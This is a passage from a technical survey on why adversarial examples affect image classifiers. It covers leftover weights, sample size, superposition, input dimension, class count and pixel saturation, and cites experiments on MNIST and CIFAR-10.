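Suppose we add 98 coordinates that are always zero to the two-point example, so that 99 of the 100 weights are unused. If the weight of x₁ ends at 1 and the unused weights have size 1, the distance to the boundary is 1/√100 = 0.1. If the unused weights had started at size 0.1, the distance would be 0.71.

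Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove that the same thing happens in a simple neural network. The network has m hidden neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs zero if the sum is negative. Training changes only the weights of these neurons. The inputs have d coordinates, but the data lie in a flat subspace that leaves ℓ directions unused. If k neurons are active at an input x, then with high probability the gradient of the score along the unused directions has a norm of at least

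√(kℓ/(2md)).

Real images nearly lie in such a subspace. According to Melamed and colleagues, 216 directions account for 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 pixel values. If we ignore the remaining 5%, the other 2,856 directions are unused, and the gradient along those directions is at least 0.48 when half the neurons are active. For an input with a score of 5, the boundary is therefore at most about 10 away by the gradient estimate, compared with an ℓ2 norm of about 55 for an input whose coordinates all have size 1.

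As the earlier sine example showed, a large gradient doesn't guarantee that an adversarial perturbation exists. Melamed and colleagues therefore also construct one. They combine the leftover initial weights of all the neurons into a single direction, which raises the input of the neurons that count towards one label and lowers the input of the others. The same direction, with a suitable sign and length, works for many inputs. If a share q of the neurons is active and counts towards the opposite label, the perturbation's norm is at most

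8√2 · |score| · (1/q) · √(d/ℓ).

This theorem requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)log(m²d), so with the CIFAR-10 figures it covers only networks with at most eight hidden neurons. If a quarter of those neurons count towards the opposite label, the bound for an input with a score of 1 is 47, which is nearly the norm of the input. The theorem proves that leftover weights can cause adversarial perturbations, but it does not predict the size of the perturbations in practical image networks.

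The analysis suggests two remedies, and Melamed and colleagues prove that both can help in their setting. One is to start training with smaller weights. The other is to penalize the squared size of the weights, which shrinks the unused ones because nothing in the data counteracts the penalty.

### How many examples a robust classifier needs

A small training sample can also cause random errors in the weights. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) gives a theoretical model of this. As Ilyas and colleagues summarise it, one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier in that model, but a robust one needs on the order of √d examples.

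We can see the effect in a Gaussian problem with 10,000 coordinates, each with standard deviation 5 and a mean equal to the label, which is +1 or −1. A simple way to learn a linear classifier is to multiply each training example by its label and use the average as the weight vector. With one training example, every weight is 1 plus noise with standard deviation 5. This noise mostly cancels when the classifier sums over the coordinates of a new example, so it typically misclassifies only about 0.004% of unperturbed examples.

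An adversary can prevent the cancellation by choosing the sign of the change in every coordinate. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, it lowers the score by about 20,000, which is half the sum of the absolute weights, while the average score is about 10,000. The robust error is therefore over 99.9%. It falls to about 43% with five training examples and about 0.4% with ten. The distribution allows a robust error below 10⁻²², so the fragility at small sample sizes comes entirely from errors in the weights.

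Xiong and colleagues report that learning a robust classifier requires more samples for a mixture of Gaussians than for a mixture of Bernoulli distributions, whose coordinates take only two values. Suppose each of 10,000 coordinates is 1 or −1 and agrees with the label 60% of the time. The ratio of mean to standard deviation is then about 1/5, as in the Gaussian problem. A classifier learned from one example has a clean error of about 0.002%. If it first rounds each coordinate to 1 or −1, as in the earlier example with binary pixels, its robust error is the same at any ℓ∞ budget below 1.

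Without rounding, changing every coordinate by 0.1 can lower the score by 1,000, and the average score is only about 400. The Bernoulli data therefore require fewer examples only if the classifier uses the gap between the two values.

### More features than dimensions

Recent work examines another source of fragility, superposition, in which a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions. The network cannot then give each feature a direction perpendicular to all the others, so activating one feature also slightly activates others. This effect is called interference.

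If only a few features are active at a time, the interference is usually small. But suppose 50 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, so activating one of them by 1 activates the target by 0.1. An adversary who activates all 50 by 0.1 each activates the target by 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. They varied how often each feature was active in the data. When features were active less often, the networks generally packed more of them into each dimension, and perturbations of a fixed relative size caused larger reconstruction errors. Adversarial training reduced the packing and the errors. The networks don't assign labels, so the experiment doesn't measure distance to a decision boundary.

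Correlations between features influence how a network arranges them. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained small classifiers with fewer internal dimensions than classes. Each input contained evidence for several classes, and the correct label was the class with the most evidence. The table shows how often a perturbation made for one network also fooled another trained from a different random start.

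| Correlations in the data | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Features active in pairs | 33% |
| Every feature correlated with its neighbours in a ring | 98% |

Features that are often active together interfere most, so training arranges them to reduce this interference. When the correlations are strong, few arrangements do this well, and separately trained networks end up with nearly the same one. The correlations therefore determine which perturbations work and whether they transfer, but this experiment did not test whether they change the size of the perturbation needed.

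For a fixed perturbation budget, robustness in these small classifiers depended on how many classes shared each dimension. In networks with two internal dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% with one class per dimension to 11.1% with four. When Stevinson and colleagues gave each class its own dimension, none of their 1,000 attacks succeeded, because any perturbation that changed the prediction also changed the correct label.

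The results for image networks are less clear. Stevinson and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks whose last layer before the class scores had between 2 and 10 dimensions. Increasing the dimensions from 2 to 10 reduced the average overlap between classes in this layer from 0.61 to 0.12, but raised accuracy under attacks with a budget of 2/255 only from 11.5% to 13.8%. The overlap did predict how a perturbation affected the scores of the other classes. Superposition in earlier layers could still matter. Gorton and Lewis found indirect signs of less superposition in adversarially trained image networks, but they could not change superposition directly to test its effect.

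Superposition offers another explanation for the relabelling experiment. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations contained interfering combinations of useful features, which a new network could learn from. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with the directions that decide the label. If so, the data would determine which features are worth learning, but how small a change can reverse them would depend on how the network represents them.

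## What input dimension and the number of classes contribute

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave the best-known argument that input dimension matters in 2014. An adversary who changes each of d pixel values by t can shift the score of a linear classifier with weight vector w by t‖w‖₁, which is td times the average absolute weight. The perturbation's ℓ∞ norm is t regardless of d, so with enough pixels, tiny changes add up to a large change in the score. Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, note that this explanation became widely accepted.

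But the score of an unperturbed image can grow with d too, so the effect of extra coordinates depends on how much evidence about the class they add. In the earlier Gaussian problem, with 100 coordinates and every entry of μ equal to 0.3, the mean ℓ∞ distance to the Bayes boundary was 0.3. With 10,000 such coordinates it is still 0.3. If μ instead keeps its length of 3, the same total evidence is spread over more coordinates, each entry is 3/√d, and the mean distance falls to 0.03.

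Before training, a network's weights don't depend on the data, but dimension still has an effect. The weights of a neuron with d inputs are commonly drawn at random with a standard deviation of about 1/√d, which keeps the neuron's output at about the same size for any d. The weight vector then has an ℓ2 norm of about 1 and an ℓ1 norm of about 0.8√d. For an input with a score of 1, the ℓ∞ distance to the decision boundary is 0.023 with the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image and 0.0032 with the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image. The ℓ2 distance is 1 in both cases, but the ℓ2 norm of an input with coordinates of size 1 grows from 55 to 388.

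Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved in 2018 that the ℓ1 norm of the gradient also grows in proportion to √d in deep networks at initialisation. Whether this still holds after training depends on the data and the training method. Enlarging images is a simple way to test it.

### Enlarged digits

Shafahi and colleagues enlarged the MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of b by b identical pixels. With b = 4, the dimension rises from 784 to 12,544 (112 by 112 pixels), but the images contain no new information. They proved that the ℓ2 perturbation needed to fool every possible classifier becomes exactly b times as large.

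- The distance can't grow by more than b. An adversary facing a classifier for enlarged images can use only perturbations that are constant within each block. It is then in effect attacking a classifier for the original images. If a perturbation of norm ε works there, copying each of its entries b² times gives one of norm bε that works on the enlarged image.
- The distance can grow by as much as b. Given a robust classifier for the original images, we can average each block of an enlarged image and pass the result to that classifier. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so averaging shrinks a perturbation's ℓ2 norm by a factor of at least b. To produce a change of norm ε after averaging, the adversary needs a perturbation of norm at least bε.

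Enlarging an image also multiplies its ℓ2 norm by b, so the size of the perturbation relative to the image does not change. By the same two arguments, the best possible ℓ∞ distance stays the same. In the cube theorem, the peak density of the enlarged classes rises just fast enough to cancel the effect of the larger perturbation.

Networks trained in the ordinary way became easier to fool as the digit images grew, even though a classifier that averages each block would have avoided this. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the training process was at fault. With adversarial training, the curve of errors against ε doubled in width from 28 by 28 images to 56 by 56, and doubled again at 112 by 112, as the theorem predicts for the best classifiers. Shafahi and colleagues suspect that these networks are close to the fundamental limit. The doubling alone doesn't establish this, since it would also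 occur if the networks reached only half of the limit at every size.

One possible reason ordinary training fails is that it leaves some initial weights in place. Suppose a linear classifier for the original digits ends up with a weight vector of norm 1. On enlarged digits, weights with a norm of only 1/b give the same scores. But the enlarged digits leave a fraction 1 − 1/b² of the directions unused, and the initial weights in those directions have a squared norm of 1 − 1/b². The total squared norm is therefore still 1, so the ℓ2 distance stays the same instead of growing by a factor of b.

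### Random noise and adversarial perturbations

Networks often withstand random noise much larger than the adversarial perturbations that fool them. Suppose a flat boundary lies at ℓ2 distance δ from an image with input dimension d. A random perturbation of norm R has no preferred direction, so its component towards the boundary has a standard deviation of R/√d. It has a fair chance of crossing the boundary only if R is at least about δ√d, which is about 55δ for CIFAR-10.

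Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested this on CIFAR-10 in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*. They trained a separate network for each of the 45 pairs of classes and found the smallest perturbation along the gradient that changed each image's label. They then added 2,000 random perturbations to the image, scaled to 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the norm of the successful attack. Even at 10 times the norm, the random perturbations mostly failed to change the label. If the boundary were flat, each random perturbation of that size would have about a 1.5 in 100 million chance of changing it.

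This gap can widen with dimension even when the boundary gets no closer. In the earlier Gaussian example, adding 9,900 noise coordinates to the first 100 left the mean distance to the boundary, and so the perturbation an adversary needs, at 3. The random noise needed to cross the boundary rose from about 30 to about 300, because random noise became less effective.

For perturbations measured in the ℓ∞ norm, the gap between random noise and an adversary also depends on the features that the classifier uses. If noise changes every coordinate by t with a random sign, the score typically changes by t‖w‖₂. An adversary who chooses the signs can change it by t‖w‖₁. The ratio of the adversarial change to the random one is √d if all the weights have the same size, and 1 if only one coordinate has any weight.

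Sutton and colleagues also analyse a model in which each class is spread evenly over a ball of radius 1. The centres of the two balls are 0.1 apart, so the balls overlap across most of their width. The model has 196,608 dimensions, the number of values in a 256 by 256 colour image. In that many dimensions, nearly all of each ball's volume lies close to the plane through its centre that is parallel to the boundary between the classes, about 0.05 from that boundary. The overlap therefore causes almost no errors. The researchers prove that more than 99.99% of examples have an adversarial perturbation of norm 0.06 or less, while random noise of norm up to 2.5 causes an error with probability at most about two in a billion.

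The small gap between the centres affects this result. When Sutton and colleagues instead let the two classes fill complementary halves of one ball, random noise of a fixed norm caused errors at a noticeable rate in any dimension. Typical examples then lie about 1/√d from the boundary, and this distance shrinks at the same rate as the distance the noise moves them towards it.

Training on images with large random perturbations was also a poor defence, because it reduced accuracy a lot without making the networks much less susceptible to attacks.

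The relevant dimension can be smaller than the number of pixels. Digits enlarged with b = 4 have 12,544 pixel values but vary in at most 784 directions. Random noise needs to be about 28 times as large as an adversarial perturbation if it is constant within each block, and about 112 times as large if it can differ at every pixel. Neighbouring pixels in a high-resolution photograph are also nearly equal, so doubling the number of pixels need not double the number of directions in which photographs vary much.

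### Photographs at four resolutions

Real photographs are a harder case than enlarged digits because they gain some detail at higher resolution. Sun and colleagues resized images from MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 and trained ordinary networks at each size. The share of correctly classified images that withstood attack generally fell as the images grew. For most of the attacks, this share was also low at the smallest sizes, where accuracy on clean images had dropped too. Sun and colleagues suspect overfitting at these sizes.

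Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues ran a larger study with the three image sets on which they measured localisation. They shrank high-resolution originals to 64 by 64, 128 by 128, 256 by 256 and 400 by 400 pixels. For each set and size, they trained four network architectures in four ways, which gave 192 models. The four ways were ordinary training, adversarial training, training on images cleaned by JPEG compression, and training on images cleaned by a denoising network.

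They attacked every model and recorded the mean squared change per pixel value that was enough to fool it on 90% of the test images it had classified correctly. The table gives this threshold for the most robust model at the smallest and largest image sizes. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the product of the mean squared change and the number of values, which is 12,288 for a 64 by 64 image and 480,000 for a 400 by 400 image.

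| Image set | Mean squared change, 64 × 64 | Mean squared change, 400 × 400 | ℓ2 norm, 64 × 64 | ℓ2 norm, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.67 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.32 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 7.11 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.08 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.93 | 1.2 |

When Food-30 images grow from 64 to 400 pixels a side, the typical change per pixel value falls from 1.8% to 0.75% of the range from black to white, so the perturbation becomes fainter, but its total ℓ2 norm rises by a factor of 2.6. Neither number alone shows whether large images are harder to protect, because enlarging an image and its perturbation would leave the change per pixel the same and multiply the ℓ2 norm by 6.25. The ℓ2 norm at 400 by 400 is 42% of what such enlargement would give for Food-30, and only 25% for VegSeed and 21% for ResynthDB.

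Dimension alone did not make this shortfall unavoidable. A classifier for 256 by 256 images could average each block of 4 by 4 pixels and pass the result to the best 64 by 64 model. For Food-30, an adversary would then need a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 4 × 2.0 = 8, but the best model trained at 256 by 256 had a threshold of only 4.1. The 8 is approximate because the study shrank its images by interpolation rather than block averaging. Averaging would reduce clean accuracy somewhat, since accuracy was typically lower at low resolution.

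Shrinking a photograph also removes information, so the data distribution changes along with the dimension. Fine texture can help tell two foods apart, but an adversary can alter it with faint changes. A network can learn to use this texture only if its training images are large enough to show it. The relative decline was strongest for ResynthDB, where the differences between the image generators are subtle. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that resolution may matter more when a classifier must rely on weak cues.

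One of the four architectures uses CLIP, an image encoder from OpenAI, and resizes every image to 224 by 224 pixels before encoding it, so the encoder always receives 150,528 values. With ordinary training on Food-30, the mean squared change still fell from 3.99 × 10⁻⁶ to 6.12 × 10⁻⁷ as the original images grew, which the number of encoder inputs cannot explain. A more likely reason is that a 64 by 64 image and any perturbation of it contain only coarse patterns after enlargement, whereas a 400 by 400 image and its perturbation can contain fine ones.

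The limit on perturbation size during adversarial training may also have contributed. Training used at most 200 attack steps of size 0.01 at every resolution. If the step size is an ℓ2 length, as is usual for this attack, no training perturbation had a norm above 2. Spread evenly over a 400 by 400 image, a perturbation of that norm changes each pixel less than a sixth as much as it would in a 64 by 64 image. This limit can't be the whole explanation, because models without adversarial training declined too.

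Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe their result as an empirical curse of dimensionality. They leave open whether it comes from geometry, from the data or from the networks.

### Class means on a simplex, a line and a grid

Adding classes can also leave the distance to the boundary unchanged or shrink it drastically, depending on where the classes lie. Suppose K class means are the corners of a regular simplex, a shape whose corners are all equally far apart, like an equilateral triangle for K = 3 or a regular tetrahedron for K = 4. If the corners are 12 apart, every mean is 6 from the boundary with each other class. This is true for any K, as long as the inputs have at least K − 1 dimensions.

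Now place the K means evenly along a line segment of length L. Neighbouring means are L/(K − 1) apart, so each mean is

L/(2(K − 1))

from the nearest boundary. With L = 12, that is 6 for two classes but only 0.67 for ten.

Even on the simplex, extra classes have some effect on individual examples. Examples of a Gaussian class scatter around its mean, and with more classes, each example is more likely to be displaced towards at least one of the others. If each coordinate has standard deviation 1, the average distance falls by about E/√2, where E is the expected maximum of K − 1 standard normal variables.

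| Number of classes K | Simplex: distance from a mean | Simplex: average distance from an example | Segment: distance from a mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 6 | 4.9 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 3.7 | 0.006 |

Between these extremes, class means can be farther apart when they differ in more dimensions. Suppose 1,024 means form a grid inside a cube with sides of length L. In one dimension, neighbouring means are L/1,023 apart. In two dimensions, the grid has 32 means along each side, L/31 apart. In five dimensions it has four along each side, L/3 apart, and in ten dimensions it has two along each side, L apart.

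For any distribution, dividing the same images into finer classes cannot reduce the lowest possible robust error. A classifier for cats and individual dog breeds becomes a classifier for cats and dogs if we ignore the breed, which can only remove decision boundaries. This rule doesn't cover new classes that add new images.

### Classes that fill a cube

For data that fill the unit cube evenly, the isoperimetric inequality gives a limit that does depend on K. Suppose each class fills 1/K of the cube and a classifier gives each label an equal share of the volume. The other labels then fill 1 − 1/K of the cube. A version of the inequality for sets of any size, which Shafahi and colleagues also prove, says that this region grows to a volume of at least

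Φ(α + √(2π)·ε), where α = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/K),

when we add every point within an ℓ2 distance ε. As in the cube theorem, the safe share of a class is at most its density, here K, times the leftover volume.

For ε = 0.5 and K = 2, α is 0 and the other label's region grows to Φ(1.25) = 0.895. This leaves a volume of 0.105, so at most 21% of a class is safe, and at least 79% is misclassified or has an adversarial perturbation of this size. The same calculation gives at least 94% for 10 classes and at least 99% for 1,000.

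To guarantee that at least half of the examples are vulnerable, a perturbation must have a size of at least 0.27 with two classes, 0.14 with ten and 0.08 with a thousand. Increasing the number of classes 500-fold therefore lowers this threshold by a factor of about 3.4, in any number of dimensions. The calculation assumes evenly spread data, so it has the same weakness as the cube theorem when applied to photographs.

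Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extend the cube theorem to targeted attacks, which must produce a particular label. If every label covers at least 1/K of the cube, the proof requires an extra ℓ2 distance of √(ln K/π), which is 0.86 for 10 classes and 1.48 for 1,000. A smaller target region is harder to reach, but the extra distance grows very slowly with K.

### Class counts in trained networks

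Sun and colleagues tested how the number of classes affects robustness. They trained ordinary networks on images labeled 0 to n from MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, and gradually increased n. Robustness fell as the number of classes rose, with some random variation. They attribute the drop to more complicated decision boundaries.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of the number of classes, because each step also added training images and introduced particular classes in a fixed order. Sun and colleagues found elsewhere in the same work that the amount of data affects robustness. The order matters too, because some pairs of classes are more similar than others. In CIFAR-10, airplanes and cars are the first two classes, cats are the fourth and dogs are the sixth. Sutton and colleagues' two-class networks had a test accuracy of 96% for airplanes and cars but 83% for cats and dogs. Adding dogs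 to a set that already has cats therefore introduces a similar pair as well as one more class.

Comparing different image sets gives a different order. At 64 by 64 pixels, the best models of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues had ℓ2 thresholds of 0.93 for the 10 classes of ResynthDB, 2.9 for the 15 classes of VegSeed and 2.0 for the 30 classes of Food-30. ResynthDB has the fewest classes but needed the smallest perturbations. Its ten generators all received the same text prompts, so images from different classes can show the same scene. The sets also differ in the amount of training data and the best architecture, so this comparison doesn't isolate the number of classes either. It does rule out class count as the dominant factor here.

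An untargeted attack can use whichever wrong label is closest. More classes give it more labels to choose from, but its advantage over a targeted attack did not grow between 10 and 30 classes. At 64 by 64 pixels, the ℓ2 norm for a targeted attack, averaged over targets, was 1.9 times the norm for an untargeted attack on both ResynthDB and Food-30, and 2.0 times on VegSeed.

### The lowest robust error with several classes

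The matching method described earlier gives the lowest possible robust error for two classes. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) extends it to any number of classes.

With more than two classes, an adversary may be able to make three or more examples identical. For instance, three equally likely examples from three different classes could lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length s. When ε is below s/2, a classifier can get all three right. Once ε reaches s/2, the adversary can move any two of them to their midpoint. A classifier that picks between the two possible labels at random at such points is right half the time, so the lowest robust error is 1/2, the same as for two examples. The lowest robust error rises to 2/3 when ε reaches about 0.58s, the distance from each corner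 to the centre of the triangle, because the adversary can then move all three examples to the centre.

To find the lowest robust error for a whole dataset, Dai and colleagues list every group of examples from different classes that can all be perturbed to the same point. They give each example a probability of being classified correctly and require these probabilities to add up to at most 1 within each group. They then use a linear program to maximise the average probability under these limits, and its solution gives the lowest error.

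Conflicts between different pairs of classes can add up. Suppose that in every pair of classes, 5% of each class's examples conflict with an example from the other class, and that the conflicting examples are different for every pair. With two classes, the lowest robust error is 2.5%. With ten, 45% of each class's examples are in conflict, and the lowest robust error is 22.5%.

In real datasets, most of the conflicts come from a few pairs of classes. For MNIST at an ℓ2 budget of 3, the pairs 4/9 and 7/9 had much higher errors than all the others. For CIFAR-10 at a budget of 4, the bird/deer pair had the highest error, and the errors for bird/frog and frog/deer were also quite high. The effect of adding a class therefore depends mainly on whether it resembles one already in the dataset.

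The limit on robustness can also differ even when the number of classes is the same. For the digits 1, 4 and 7, the lowest robust error on the training set was 0.45% at ε = 2, 11% at ε = 3 and 26% at ε = 3.5. Dai and colleagues found that the error rose more slowly with ε for three other classes that were generally less similar.

Overlaps among three or more examples had little effect at the budgets researchers commonly use. For all ten classes of CIFAR-10 at ε = 3, Dai and colleagues found 3 million overlapping groups of three and 10 million of four, but including them didn't change the lower limit on the error. In the three-class problems, groups of three had an effect only once the error exceeded about 40%. The exact solution for ten classes required too much computation, but at small budgets an upper limit on the lowest robust error was close to the lower limit.

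Trained networks fell far short of these limits. On airplanes, birds and ships from CIFAR-10, TRADES training did not get the error much below 60% even on the training images, compared with 67% for guessing, at a budget where the lowest possible error was near zero. Larger networks helped only at the smallest budget tested, and leaving out the examples that even the best classifier gets wrong didn't help. The gap was much larger than in earlier work on two classes, and Dai and colleagues infer that current robust training fits data less well when there are more classes. If so, adding classes can make trained networks less robust well before it affects the lowest possible error. But the studies they compare used different classes and training setups, which may explain part of the difference.

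## Experiments that change the data and keep dimension and classes fixed

Shafahi and colleagues trained networks on MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels and on CIFAR-10 photographs. The enlarged digits have 3,136 values per image and the photographs have 3,072, and both sets have ten classes, so neither dimension nor class count would explain a difference in perturbation size. The CIFAR-10 networks failed at far smaller ℓ2 perturbations, and the gap remained with adversarial training.

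They attribute the gap at least partly to how widely the images are spread. Neighbouring pixels are less correlated in photographs than in digits, so the CIFAR-10 classes should have a lower peak density, and the cube theorem would then allow less robustness. But the earlier localisation measurements suggest that the cube theorem is uninformative for photographs at realistic budgets. In the matching experiment by Bhagoji and colleagues, robustness also became impossible at a larger ℓ2 budget for the CIFAR-10 classes than for the MNIST classes, although that experiment used digits at their original size.

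Digits and photographs differ in so many ways that this comparison can't show which difference matters. Ding and colleagues instead changed the pixel values of one dataset at a time.

### Smoothing digits and saturating photographs

Most MNIST pixels are either black or white, while pixel values in CIFAR-10 photographs are spread over the whole range. Ding and colleagues made the digits greyer and moved the photographs' pixel values towards the extremes, in steps, without changing the images' size or labels. They trained and tested new networks on each version. The adversary perturbs an image after this change, so the experiment tests how the data affect robustness and is not a defence for the original images.

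Smoothing a digit replaces each pixel with the average of the s by s square around it, unless the original pixel is brighter. For example, a vertical stroke three pixels wide gives the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. With s = 3, the averages are 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0, so the smoothed row is 0, 1/3, 1, 1, 1, 1/3, 0. The stroke stays white and gains a grey edge on each side.

To saturate a photograph to level p, they replace every pixel value x with

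½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p).

Level 2 leaves every value unchanged. Higher levels push values away from mid-grey (0.5) towards 0 or 1, and level ∞ makes every value exactly 0 or 1. A value of 0.6 becomes 0.72 at level 4 and 0.91 at level 16. Level 1 pulls values towards mid-grey, so 0.6 becomes 0.52. At every finite level the map is one-to-one, so the lowest possible clean error stays the same.

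The table gives the results for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, or about 0.031. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the adversarially trained network classifies correctly under attack. The last column, calculated from the formula, is the number of the 256 possible pixel values that an adversary with this budget can push past mid-grey.

| Saturation level | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy | Values that can cross mid-grey |
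|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% | 64 |
| 2 (original) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% | 16 |
| 3 | 94.5% | 82.9% | 51.7% | 4 |
| 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% | 2 |
| 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% | 0 |
| 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% | 0 |
| 64 | 89.6% | 79.5% | 79.3% | 0 |
| ∞ | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% | 0 |

Between the original images and level 16, robust accuracy rises by 36 points, while clean accuracy under ordinary training falls by only 2. (The paper's text gives 79.7% for level 16, but its table lists that figure for level ∞.) At level 16 the attack failed to change 98.4% of the network's predictions, so nearly all the remaining errors also occur on clean images.

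Smoothing had the opposite effect on MNIST. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, robust accuracy was 98.1% for digits with every pixel rounded to 0 or 1, 95.1% for the original digits, 91.3% for digits smoothed with s = 3 and 83.1% with s = 8. Robust error therefore grew about ninefold from the rounded digits to the smoothest ones. The smoothest digits were nonetheless slightly easier to classify with ordinary training, with a clean error of 1.0%, compared with 1.5% for the rounded digits.

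An attack can miss adversarial perturbations, so these robust accuracies could be too high. As a check, Ding and colleagues also used a training method by Wong and Kolter that gives a certified robust error, which is a proven upper limit on the error any attack within the budget can cause. It was 3.00% for the rounded digits and 37.70% for the original ones. The 37.70% mostly reflects how loose the certificate is or how poorly the method trains on grey pixels, because the attack on the adversarially trained network caused only 4.9% errors on the same digits. The limit for the rounded digits is low enough to be strong evidence of robustness, however loose it is.

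### Values that cannot cross mid-grey

The earlier argument about rounding binary pixels explains much of the CIFAR-10 result. CIFAR-10 stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the value just above mid-grey is 128/255. Saturation to level 8 moves it to 0.625. Its distance from 0.5 is then four times the attack budget, so no permitted perturbation can push any pixel past mid-grey.

A classifier for these images can therefore round every pixel and then apply the ordinary network for level ∞, which classifies 80.3% of test images correctly. The rounding classifier's robust accuracy is also 80.3% at level 8 and every higher level. Adversarial training came within about 2 percentage points of this without an explicit rounding step.

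Ordinary networks do much better than 80.3% on clean images at level 16, because they also use differences between two bright values or between two dark ones. Saturation makes these differences tiny. For example, original values of 0.9 and 1.0 are only 0.014 apart at level 16, less than half the budget, so an adversary can erase the difference. A robust network therefore can't rely on such differences, which is consistent with its clean accuracy of 79.9%.

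The explanation is less complete below level 8. At level 4 an adversary can push just two of the 256 pixel values past mid-grey, and those barely, yet robust accuracy was only 64.0%. A rounding classifier might do better, depending on how common those two values are and how much they matter to the classification. If so, adversarial training did not find a more robust classifier that exists.

With a budget of 0.3, an adversary can push any pixel in the digit images with a value between 0.2 and 0.8 past mid-grey. The original digits have few pixels in that range, but smoothing puts a band of them around every stroke, including those with the value 1/3 in the example above. The adversary can then make strokes look thicker or thinner to a classifier that rounds pixel values.

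### Edges and exposure

Fashion-MNIST has the same image size and number of classes as MNIST. Ding and colleagues trained networks on its pictures of clothing, and on line drawings they made from the pictures with an edge detector. The drawings contain less information, and networks with ordinary training were less accurate on them (88.3%, compared with 92.7% on the pictures). But adversarially trained networks had higher robust accuracy on the drawings (86.6%) than on the pictures (65.3%).

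Adversarial training also lowered clean accuracy by only 1 point on the drawings, compared with 11.5. A dataset can therefore be harder to classify but easier to protect. This again fits the rounding argument, since the drawings have only two pixel values.

Most real datasets differ less than a photograph and a line drawing do, so Ding and colleagues also tried a milder change, gamma correction. This standard way to adjust a photograph's exposure replaces each pixel value x with x^γ. They used values of γ between 0.6, which brightens the image, and 1.4, which darkens it. Clean accuracy hardly changed with ordinary training, but both clean and robust accuracy varied considerably with adversarial training.

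Gamma correction changes the contrast in dark and bright areas. Pixel values of 0.1 and 0.2 end up 0.13 apart at γ = 0.6 and 0.065 apart at γ = 1.4, so a perturbation budget of 0.031 covers about twice as large a fraction of the gap in the second case. For values of 0.8 and 0.9, the budget covers the larger fraction at γ = 0.6. Two collections of the same scenes, taken with different camera settings, could therefore give different robust accuracies with the same training method.

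### Tests of possible causes

Saturation also reduces the room for perturbations, because a white pixel can't become brighter. In a binary image, each of the 3,072 values can move in only one direction, so the volume of allowed perturbations is smaller by a factor of 2³⁰⁷² than for an image whose values are all far from 0 and 1. Ding and colleagues tested whether this matters by letting the attack push values outside the range from 0 to 1.

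Allowing perturbed pixels to go outside the valid range made almost no difference. Robust accuracy went from 43.2% to 43.0% for the original CIFAR-10 images, stayed at 79.4% for level 16 and fell from 79.7% to 79.4% for level ∞. The largest drop was for the rounded digits, from 98.1% to 96.1%. A rounding classifier would not be affected at all, because a pixel brighter than white still rounds to white.

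Distance between classes was a more promising candidate. For each image, Ding and colleagues averaged the ℓ2 distances to the nearest 10% of images from other classes. They then averaged the smallest 10% of these averages within each class. This measure rose with saturation and was generally higher when robust accuracy was higher.

To test whether the distance between classes caused the difference in robustness, they reduced the contrast of the original and the rounded digits until this distance matched that of the smoothed digits. At a distance of 7.12, robust accuracy was 91.3% for digits smoothed with s = 3, 94.6% for the original digits and 98.6% for the rounded ones. The order was the same at distances of 7.01 and 6.85. So an average ℓ2 distance between classes doesn't determine robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations.

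An explanation based on how far the pixel values lie from mid-grey fits these results better. Multiplying the contrast of the rounded digits by 0.821 to match the distance put every value 0.41 from mid-grey. That is still more than the budget of 0.3, so rounding removes every permitted perturbation. Ding and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they conclude that the problem is too complex for a definitive answer.

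They also varied the width of the networks and the number of training images. Robust accuracy was higher on saturated images at all three widths. From narrow to wide, it was 35.0%, 45.5% and 43.2% on the original CIFAR-10 images and 65.0%, 75.5% and 79.4% at saturation level 16. The widest network's robust accuracy on the original training images was 90.3%, so its errors came mostly from generalizing poorly to new images. More training data kept improving the results on CIFAR-10.

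A fixed budget makes all of these comparisons harder to interpret. A pixel value of 0.6 in an original photograph is 0.1 from mid-grey, but at level 16 it moves to 0.41 from mid-grey. A budget of 0.031 therefore covers 31% of that distance in the original and 8% at level 16. In one sense, the adversary is weaker at level 16 relative to the contrast of the image. Whether this is a flaw depends on whether a change of 0.031 is equally visible in both images, which the experiments did not measure.

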